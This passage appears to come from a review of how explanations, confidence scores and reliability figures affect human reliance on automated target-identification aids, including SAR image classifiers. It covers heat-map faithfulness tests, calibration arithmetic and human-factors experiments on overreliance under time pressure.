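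*X-Fake* (2024) uses counterfactuals to find unrealistic details in simulated SAR images. Its generative model is a network trained to turn short lists of numbers into SAR images. Software searches for a list that produces an image as close as possible to the original, but with the correct label and low uncertainty. The explanation is the difference between this image and the original.

The same method could show that the network would change its label from "tank" to "truck" if a long bright line at the front of the target were removed. An analyst could check this reason by looking for a gun barrel in a photograph. This works only if the analyst can tell what the altered pixels represent, which is harder in a radar image.

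Software can also compare the network's final features for a new image with those stored for every training image, and display the closest matches. Analysts can then compare the images and check when and where each one was taken. But two images may match because both show wet grass, and if the vehicle's type is missing from the training data, every match will show a different type of vehicle.

Shaya tested a version of this problem by training networks on 40 vehicle types, thirty with images at two depression angles and ten with images at only one. He then tested the networks at the angle the ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly identified only 9.0 per cent of images of the ten types and mislabelled 89.5 per cent as one of the other thirty. Accuracy on those thirty was 68.6 per cent, so the networks would have seemed fairly competent at that angle.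 When none of the types had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent, so adding images at that angle for thirty types had made the results worse for the other ten.

Shaya suggests calculating the gap between the angle of the new image and that of the nearest training image of each candidate type, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training data, average accuracy was 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. Unlike a heat map or a confidence score, the statement "The nearest reference image of this tank is 45 degrees away" gives a reason for doubt that can be checked, because the angle comes from the record of how the radar collected the image.

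Concept-based methods try to name a network's internal features. Software groups similar patterns of features, and people name each group by looking at the image patches that produce it, such as wheels or windows. The software then estimates how important each concept is for a label. A person reading a list of these concepts and their importance would assume that a simple weighted sum of them could reproduce the network's scores. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* and found that many visually convincing explanations were not faithful.

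Part-based models use named parts to recognise a target. Wang and colleagues break a SAR network's features into simple reflectors whose echoes are known from radar physics, such as a cylinder, a dihedral (two plates meeting at an angle) and a trihedral (three plates meeting at a corner). They then compute the label as a weighted sum of these parts, and report accurate recognition on four datasets. In one version, however, the software forms its own groups of reflectors, which may not match any named shape.

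A specialist could compare "a cylinder above two dihedrals" with a drawing of the vehicle. Most commanders would need someone to translate the phrase into "a gun barrel above the hull", and that translation could introduce mistakes.

The table compares how much computing each method needs, assuming one run of the network takes 5 milliseconds. The numbers of runs for Score-CAM, LIME and counterfactuals are examples, because they vary with the network and settings.

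| Method | Question it answers | Work for one image | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Which regions raised the score? | One run forwards and one backwards | 0.02 seconds |
| Score-CAM | Which regions raised the score? | 2,048 runs, one for each feature map | 10 seconds |
| LIME | Which patches supported the label? | 1,000 runs with patches hidden | 5 seconds |
| Shapley, 3 regions | How much did each region add? | 8 runs | 0.04 seconds |
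| Shapley, 20 regions | How much did each region add? | 1,048,576 runs | 87 minutes |
| Counterfactual | What would change the label? | 500 search steps, plus a generative model trained beforehand | 10 seconds |
| Nearest examples | Which known images are similar? | One run and a search of stored features | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Concepts or parts | Which named parts supported the label? | About one run, after preparing the concepts or parts | Under 0.1 seconds |

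Processing many copies at once would shorten these times, and software can estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. An officer also usually has more time to assess a SAR image of a parked vehicle than to respond to an incoming missile. How long the officer takes to interpret the result will often matter more than the computing time.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

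A deletion test removes the areas that a map marks as most important, a few at a time, and records how fast the network's confidence in its label falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than it does when removing areas at random. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important areas first, so confidence should rise quickly.

The result of a deletion test depends on how the areas are removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps on a network that classified breast scans. Their score was the network's average confidence over the whole deletion process, so lower is better. When they blacked out the marked areas, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than random deletion at 0.355. When they instead excluded the same areas from the network's internal calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, much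 better than random deletion at 0.512.

This problem is likely to be worse with SAR images, where shadows appear black, because the network may respond to a blacked-out part of a tank as if it were a new shadow. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because there is no sure way to remove one feature without affecting others, and because networks behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data.

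Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the heat map for the same image changes. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what it learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

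Grad-CAM passed both tests. Another method, Guided Backpropagation, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such a map of a SAR image could outline a tank even if the network had learned nothing about tanks.

Recent results are more mixed. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on a network that detects crop diseases. After the researchers randomised the final classifier, the correlation between Grad-CAM's original and new maps was 0.39, and it fell below 0.2 once they had also randomised the middle and early layers. For SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the next. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad as passing and Grad-CAM as passing only partly. They also argue that the outcome depends on the particular network and images, so a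 good result on photographs does not show that a method is reliable for radar.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a subtler problem with LIME and KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values from samples. Randomisation greatly changed the order of importance, but on two of the networks the maps' edges and outlines still had a correlation of about 0.86 with those of the original maps. The outlines come from the superpixels, which depend only on the image. An officer glancing at such a map might trust it because it shows a familiar tank shape, even though the values inside have changed.

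Some newer methods do better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared its maps of 100 photographs from before and after randomisation. The areas they selected overlapped by an average of only 4 per cent (shared area divided by combined area).

This test is easy to pass, because even a meaningless pattern calculated from the weights would change when the weights changed. Engineers can run a harder test by deliberately giving a network a shortcut. They could brighten the ground around every T-72 in the training images, confirm that the network relies on the bright ground, and check whether the explanation highlights it.

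### What engineers can do with the maps

Supporters of heat maps can reply that the maps are meant mainly for engineers, who use them to find faults before anyone depends on the system. The *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) used heat maps to examine photographs that a network had misclassified, and found that some seemingly unreasonable mistakes had understandable causes. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) reports an example in which LIME showed that a network was using the background to tell wolves from dogs.

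Heat maps have revealed the same fault in networks that classify SAR images. According to Shaya's literature review, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM in 2018 to a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on MSTAR, and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Unlike a commander, engineers can look for patterns across hundreds of maps, and then test a suspicion by retraining the network with the vehicles pasted onto other backgrounds.

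This is a good argument for using heat maps in development, although other methods can find the same faults. Schumacher and colleagues had shown in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods exploited the clutter in MSTAR. Shaya's checks need only two extra training runs for each test, and they produce an accuracy figure instead of a picture that someone has to interpret. Heat maps are most useful when nobody yet suspects a particular fault. Adebayo and colleagues add that a method whose maps ignore the learned weights is also useless for finding faults.

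Engineers also have to tell users about the faults they find during development. If a network relies on open grassland, for example, the commander needs to know before using it in a town. A sentence in the operating instructions would explain this better than a heat map on every image.

### From vehicle type to "hostile"

Even a perfectly faithful heat map would explain only why the network chose a vehicle type. MSTAR's labels include the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck, but not "hostile". If both sides in a war use T-72s, a map that correctly marks the turret and gun barrel can't show which side owns the tank.

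Suppose the network gives an 84 per cent chance that a vehicle is a T-72, and that figure is well calibrated. If 60 per cent of the T-72s in the area belong to the enemy, the chance that this is an enemy T-72 is only about 50 per cent. The 60 per cent has to come from intelligence or reports of friendly positions, because no pixel in the image accounts for it.

Research on what military users gain from these explanations is at an early stage. *From transparency to trust* (2026) outlines a doctoral project on explaining object detection in defence. The project will study what defence staff expect from explanations and test whether explanations lead to overreliance when the system's reliability changes.

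The most useful reason to show a commander looking at a possible T-72 may come from outside the neural network. For example, "No friendly tanks reported within 10 km; last report 40 minutes old" bears directly on whether the vehicle is hostile, and the commander can check it by radio.

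## Experiments with identification aids that state their reliability instead of their reasons

A system can report how often its labels are right, or its confidence in a particular label, instead of giving reasons. An officer can read a percentage in about a second, and engineers can supply one for an opaque network as easily as for an interpretable model. Much of the research on such figures concerns identification aids for infantry, which give answers without reasons.

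Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on a Canadian defence research project, describes a type of aid in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends out a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. An answer means "friend" and no answer means "unknown", which covers enemies, civilians and friendly soldiers whose transponders are missing or broken. The aid has the same weakness as IFF on a warship, and the soldier has to decide how much to rely on an "unknown" result.

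### What "95 per cent right" means

The imagined classifier near a busy air route correctly labelled 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 95 per cent of the rest. If one in 100 contacts was hostile, then out of 10,000 contacts it labelled 95 of the 100 hostile aircraft "hostile", along with 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of its 590 "hostile" labels, or about 16 per cent, were therefore correct.

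| Label | Hostile contacts | Other contacts | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | 95 | 495 | 95 of 590, or 16% |
| "Not hostile" | 5 | 9,405 | 9,405 of 9,410, or 99.9% |

As a formula:

P(hostile, given the label) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. The odds that a contact is hostile start at 1 to 99, and a "hostile" label multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. A second, equally accurate classifier that makes its mistakes on different contacts multiplies them by 19 again, which brings them to 361 to 99, a probability of 78 per cent. If both classifiers depend on the same broken IFF receiver, the second label adds almost no information.

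In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) work through the same calculation for an airport security alarm. They point out that designers can quote three kinds of figure for one system. Hit and correct rejection rates give the shares of threats and of harmless cases that the system classifies correctly (95 per cent each in the example). Predictive values give the shares of its alarms and of its silences that are correct (16 and 99.9 per cent). The overall success rate is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly (95 per cent). All these figures are true, but an officer looking at a "hostile" label needs to know how likely that label is to be right, and only the predictive value gives that.

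Du and colleagues tested the three kinds of figure on 60 university students. In each ten-second trial, a student used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, and could switch to another screen to look for a person in four drone photographs. An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it found someone, and otherwise stayed silent. A person appeared in the photographs in 30 per cent of the trials. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one. The last two columns give the results for the weaker detector and then the better one.

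| Figure shown to the student | Weaker detector | Better detector | Accepted silence without looking | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74% | 90% | 47%, 80% | 10.58, 12.15 |
| Predictive values (alarm, silence) | 54%, 92% | 78%, 97% | 84%, 91% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87%, 69% | 93%, 89% | 38%, 60% | 9.93, 11.38 |

Students who saw hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly worse than the other two groups. They kept checking photographs when the detector was silent, although it was nearly always right when silent, and the circle drifted while they looked. The groups were almost equally good at finding people, with 84 to 86 per cent of answers right with the weaker detector and 90 to 91 per cent with the better one. Choosing the right reliability figure therefore improved how the students divided their attention but had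 little effect on how accurately they identified people.

Earlier studies of such figures had mixed results. In a study that Du and colleagues review, Walliser and colleagues told people handling four drones how often the target recognition software was correct, and performance improved. Fletcher and colleagues drew rings around simulated sonar returns to show how likely each was to be a target, and found no overall improvement in telling targets from noise.

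### Experiments with "friend" and "unknown"

People find it hard to use an aid well when they don't know how reliable it is. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse (relying too much on the aid) was more common than disuse (relying on it too little) at every level of reliability, with an error rate of 27 per cent against 13 per cent for disuse.

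Suppose that, whatever the aid's reliability, students erred on 27 per cent of slides when it was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right. With the 90 per cent aid, a student would then err on 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.4 per cent of slides, compared with 10 per cent from simply copying the aid. With the 60 per cent aid, the student would err on 18.6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from copying. The best strategy therefore depends heavily on which aid the student has. Some of the errors made when the aid was wrong would have happened anyway, since people also miss camouflaged soldiers when they have no aid.

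Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people how reliable an aid is solves this problem. Their participants separated friends from enemies in a simulation, using an aid that was always correct when it answered "friend" but could answer "unknown" for a friend or an enemy. The researchers told half the participants how likely an "unknown" soldier was to be an enemy.

Counting how often a person agrees with an aid is a poor measure of reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. The researchers instead used two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how readily the person fires when in doubt. For each aid, there is a best response bias:

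threshold = (share of "unknowns" who are friends ÷ share who are enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

The soldier should fire when the target's appearance is more than a certain number of times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. This threshold depends on the share of "unknowns" that are enemies and on how bad it is to shoot a friend compared with sparing an enemy. If 80 per cent are enemies and the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.25, so the soldier should fire even if the target looks slightly more like a friend. If only half are enemies, it is 1. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the thresholds become 2.5 and 10. A soldier whose threshold is lower than the best one relies too much on "unknown" as a sign of an enemy.

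According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, and those who learned the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. Participants' beliefs about its reliability were closely related to their trust in it, and trust was related to reliance, but beliefs and reliance were only weakly related. A soldier might therefore remember the reliability figure from a briefing but not act on it.

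How reliability was displayed also mattered. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared a pie chart with a mesh that broke up as reliability fell, and showed each either together with the identification or separately from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together, and the mesh helped them tell friends from enemies. A success rate is likely to help more when it is attached to the label than when it is in a manual or a corner of the screen.

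Speed seems to be less of a problem. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes tests in which twelve soldiers had to decide under time pressure whether to fire. An identification system on the rifle did not increase their average reaction time by an amount that mattered in practice.

Soldiers also apply a disclosed reliability figure to individual targets. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports a test in which 28 soldiers looked for human figures in a virtual environment, by day and by night. Software highlighted the figures it detected, but it was more likely to detect one side than the other. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, said that soldiers who knew of this bias were more likely to identify targets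 in line with it. If the software mostly detects enemies, it is sensible for soldiers to take that into account, but doing so also makes them more likely to shoot a highlighted friend.

A briefing can have the same effect even if it gives no figure. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When the instructions mentioned a general threat, the reservists mistook slightly more friends and civilians for enemies, and were not significantly better at recognising real enemies. In effect, the instructions had raised their estimate of how common enemies were. A commander who expects an attack will be influenced by that expectation as well as by the percentage on the screen.

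### Cadets, the public and advice about aircraft

Nearly all of these participants saw one kind of adviser. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) varied who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was and whether the advice was right. They gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

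Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, five easy and five hard. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. They read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions or was still being tested. In some rounds, they received no advice.

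| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

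The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was and hardly at all to whether it was a machine. The public's responses to the two descriptions were almost identical. (A summary table in the paper puts overall switching about twice as high in both groups, at 14 and 23 per cent, so the comparison between groups is safer than the exact rates.)

The cadets were also less than half as likely to follow wrong AI advice, perhaps partly because they were better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. However, the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets also had three more years to use AI and see it make mistakes.

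Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, which goes a little further than the design allows. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so a "well-tested" adviser was wrong about as often as one still being tested, and paying attention to the description could not make anyone more accurate. The cadets did show that they were willing to act on a statement about testing. This is a good habit when the statement is true, but it would mislead them if the tests had covered conditions different from their own.

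The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easy AI rounds, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. The analysis covers 516 of the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets had AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions), so it must include most of the rounds in which the cadet had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it. The study therefore cannot show how often people stubbornly refused good advice.

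### When a confidence score can be believed

A success rate is the share of a system's past labels that were correct, while a confidence score, such as "tank, 84 per cent", is supposed to show how likely the label on the screen is to be correct.

Engineers check a classifier's calibration by sorting test results into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's score with the share of its labels that are right. Suppose a classifier gives 100 labels a score of 95 per cent, and 85 are right, then gives another 100 a score of 70 per cent, and 70 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero. Their average, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error, which here is 5 points.

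If the percentages are too high, engineers can often correct them without retraining the network, commonly by dividing the raw scores by a constant before softmax converts them. Dividing the raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier example by 2 lowers the figure for the T-72 tank from 84 to 63 per cent. The order of the labels stays the same. Engineers choose the constant that makes the percentages match the results on test images.

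Good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If 1 per cent of contacts near the busy air route are hostile, software that gives every contact a 1 per cent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the commander find the hostile ones.

Calibration also holds only for contacts like those in the test. If only the mix of contacts changes, software can correct the score with the same base-rate arithmetic, but this requires knowing the new mix, which may not be possible in a war.

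A new kind of contact is harder to deal with, because softmax still divides 100 per cent among the types on its list. An object's unfamiliar features can even raise the network's confidence. Suppose an unfamiliar vehicle reflects radar more strongly than anything in the training data. In a network with small biases, and no software to even out the brightness, an image twice as bright produces raw scores about twice as high. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 become 98 per cent for "T-72". Dividing the scores by the constant of 2 lowers this only to 84 per cent, whereas the same correction gave 63 per cent for a familiar vehicle.

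*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes four problems in combining evidence about a contact, which a single percentage mixes together: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different contact, sources may contradict each other, and the true identity may be missing from the list of possibilities.

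The evidential network described earlier discarded 14 per cent of its belief as contradictory when it combined a missing IFF reply with a missing flight plan. A transferable belief model can keep that 14 per cent as a warning that the sources disagree or that the contact fits none of the categories considered. "Friendly 60 per cent, conflict 14 per cent" takes hardly longer to read than one number, and it gives the officer a reason to compare the sources.

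Even an accurate reliability figure can go out of date during a watch. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to readjust how much they rely on a system when its performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. On the Gettysburg, a success rate measured with working IFF would have been wrong once the IFF failed.

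### What an average leaves out

A strong argument for reliability figures is that they are quick to read. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a commander can read "Hostile: 16 in 100 such labels right" in about two seconds, while a 40-word explanation takes ten.

These figures are also easier to verify than explanations. Testers can compare a network's labels with known answers and count the mistakes without examining how the network works, but nobody can be sure that a heat map shows what the network relied on. Stating the error rate found in testing could have warned Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust the system.

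A reliability figure needs to be based on enough cases. If 95 of 100 "hostile" labels in a trial were correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 89 to 98 per cent. Real attackers are rare, so most test cases will come from exercises or simulations, in which the "enemy" may behave more predictably than a real one.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow wrong advice more often when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Even a truthful display of "99 per cent" could therefore discourage the officer from looking for the one case in a hundred that the aid gets wrong.

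The main objection is that the reliability figure doesn't help a person find the threats the detector missed. Du and colleagues treat it as ideal for people to accept the detector's silence about as often as it is right. If silence is right 97 per cent of the time, people would check about three silent cases in 100, and three of those 100 would be missed threats. But a person who picked three cases at random would find an average of 3 × 0.03, or 0.09, missed threats, and would have to do this about 11 times to find one. The checks are worthwhile only when something marks out the doubtful cases, such as a blurred photograph or an aircraft outside its air lane.

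The same applies to a "hostile" label that is right 16 per cent of the time. The figure is a strong reason not to fire on the label alone and to spend the remaining seconds checking, but the commander cannot work out from it whether to query the IFF again, call the pilot or look at the height.

Reliability figures can convey some of the reasons for a label if designers quote them for smaller groups of contacts. For example, "Labels that rest only on a missing IFF reply: 1 in 20 right" gives a success rate and also shows the crew the weak point in the evidence, which they can test with another query. But smaller groups leave less test data behind each figure. If engineers divide 1,000 test tracks among four height bands, five IFF conditions and five regions, each of the 100 groups has ten tracks on average. A group with eight correct labels out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere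 from about 44 to 97 per cent.

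## Experiments on explanations when time is short

A reliability figure shows how often an aid is wrong, but not which of its labels are wrong. Explanations are supposed to help people identify those labels. Researchers can test whether they do by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, showing explanations to only some of them, and setting a deadline. They then measure accuracy, speed and overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

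Few experiments meet all these conditions, and most used students or online volunteers instead of officers. Their results vary, but explanations seem to help most when people have time to check them and the display makes errors easy to see.

### How a deadline changes reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues paid online participants to solve logic puzzles about sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the participant had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. It gave a one-line reason, such as "low blood pressure", an intermediate step that participants could check against the rules.

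In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but they could take longer. Some participants received the advice and its reason with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the table, "bad advice" includes advice to choose a second-best medicine, which earned half a point.

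| When the advice appeared | Timer | Average score (maximum 1) | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, people under time pressure accepted much more of the bad advice, even though they could have checked the reason. They still scored far better than people who had no advice, so relying on the AI was mostly sensible. The average score is a poorer guide for a commander, who can destroy an airliner by accepting one mistake.

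Overreliance rose under pressure even though the advice came with a short, checkable reason. Everyone who received advice also received the reason, so the experiment cannot measure what the reason added.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working fast after it disappeared. If officers behave similarly, constant timed drills could make them hurry even when they have minutes to spare.

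*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, also found that a measure of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, varied both the deadline and the amount of explanation. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of uninhabited vehicle for a mission. Seeing more of the aid's reasoning made them more accurate, but it did not reduce the accuracy they lost under the shorter deadline.

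### A one-line reason for suspecting a ship

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task closer to work in a warship's control room. The 126 online participants in the analysis each steered a ship among six others on a simple radar-like screen. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random. Participants had no countdown and made between 5 and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

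From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half the participants also saw a one-sentence explanation, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

Participants were right 75 per cent of the time with the aid, about 25 points better than without it, but the aid alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The sentence made no significant difference to their accuracy or to the number of moves they made. When the aid was wrong, participants followed it 68 per cent of the time without the sentence and 74 per cent with it. That difference was not significant either, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 20. The sentence is therefore unlikely to have reduced overreliance by much, and it may have increased it. The sentence did raise trust in the aid, from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7.

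The pause between moves grew from 1.7 to 2.3 seconds when the sentence first appeared. At the reading speed assumed earlier, the extra 0.6 seconds is enough to read only two or three words of a 15-word sentence, so many participants probably just glanced at it. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the ships' movements may have left them with too little attention for the text.

The sentence also described behaviour that participants could already see. When they chose the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly about 93 per cent of the time, with or without the explanation. The most useful part of the sentence was probably the count. A hostile ship followed its plan on about three moves in four, so a count well below 11 out of 15 was a reason for doubt. But participants had to know this and do the arithmetic while steering.

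### Why reasons sometimes help

Other experiments have found clearer benefits. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues of 89 experiments, which found that showing people more about how an aid worked generally improved speed and reduced errors, but may have increased overreliance when the aid was wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning accepted correct advice more often, told good advice from bad more accurately and made correct decisions faster.

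Explanations also helped people diagnose faults. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and each person worked once with explanations and once without. Performance, trust and confidence were higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy had no significant effect on trust, which is worrying if explanations make people trust a poor agent more. But only about ten people worked with each level of accuracy, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

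*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a study of spacecraft faults, found that more advanced explanations were particularly helpful when the diagnosis was uncertain. A commander also most needs reasons when a contact's classification is uncertain, although a spacecraft fault may allow more time than an approaching missile.

An explanation can also discourage people from checking advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a small financial penalty to verify an automated aid's advice with a calculator. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. A ship's officer might similarly skip a second IFF query because the screen already lists the result of the first.

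### Tests with military pilots

Fighter pilots have tested an aid that suggests the class of a detected object. One display showed only text about the object, a second added the aid's suggestion, and a third also plotted the sensor readings behind the suggestion against past values. The pilots took longer with either version of the aid than with the text alone. When they could see the readings, they classified the most objects correctly and trusted the system most, but their workload was slightly higher.

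This result is encouraging because the task was real target classification and the pilots could compare the suggestion with evidence. It also supports the Navy officers who in the 1990s wanted raw data on their displays. However, the third display showed both a reason and additional data, so the data alone may have produced the improvement.

*Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* describes simulated fights between military pilots who were too far apart to see each other. One display showed the zones from which each side could successfully launch a missile, another showed only the enemy's zones, and a third showed neither. Pilots attacked best when they saw both sides' zones, but evaded better when they saw only the enemy's.

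Related air-combat experiments, using scenarios developed with Royal Air Force aircrew, compared explanations given as text, graphics or both. Participants had to choose which of three hostile aircraft posed the greatest threat. Those with low trust in the display made fewer correct decisions, particularly when the explanation was only text. Participants remembered the hostile aircraft less well when the display included explanations, and they failed to identify incorrect written explanations.

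A graphic may be easier to check than a sentence because the pilot can compare it directly with the aircraft's position. The pilot has to read and remember a sentence before comparing it with the screen.

### A first judgement before the advice

One proposed remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In the timed puzzles, this reduced the acceptance of bad advice from 59 to 44 per cent but added 14 seconds to each puzzle. Since 40 per cent of the advice was bad, it prevented about six acceptances of bad advice in every 100 puzzles, and each one prevented took nearly four minutes of extra time. Average scores did not differ significantly.

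Giving advice after participants had answered on their own helped some of them more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted bad advice. On hard puzzles with the timer, the group that accepted bad advice more often scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when it came after. The other group did about equally well either way and was faster when the advice came first.

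People's tendency to overrely was also fairly stable, so their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted how they behaved in the second. A navy could look for the same tendency in training records and use delayed advice mainly to train the officers who overrely. During an attack, 14 seconds would use nearly all of the 15 seconds available against the faster missile in the earlier example.

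A first judgement need not add time if the person can make it while information is still arriving. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of situation with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma clinicians, who listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The spoken reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinicians had 30 seconds after each one to finish answering.

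The clinicians usually decided while the report was still playing. When the display offered a recommendation, it appeared at the end, so most could use it to check an answer they had already chosen. The recommendations did not slow them significantly. But in 134 of 408 decisions, the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have corrected a mistake.

### Evidence without a recommendation

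Another remedy is to show the evidence without the answer, so that people have to think for themselves. The trauma experiment compared no support, a display that summarised the evidence and marked abnormal signs, and the same display with recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with evidence and a recommendation as with no support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with evidence alone, but the interval of 0.79 to 1.98 includes 1, which would mean no benefit. The two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation was necessary.

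The recommendations also changed few answers. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of 203 decisions after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer in 2 of 71 after seeing an incorrect one.

Something other than the recommendations may have caused part of the improvement. The two displays were identical until the end of the report, yet among final answers chosen before then, 64 per cent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in those with evidence alone. Some of this gap arises because answers that clinicians later changed were not counted as early. Differences between the cases, or chance, may explain the rest.

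Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated evidence from advice more cleanly. They gave 142 students up to 60 seconds to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and adjust for factors such as traffic. The software's recommendation was right 82.5 per cent of the time.

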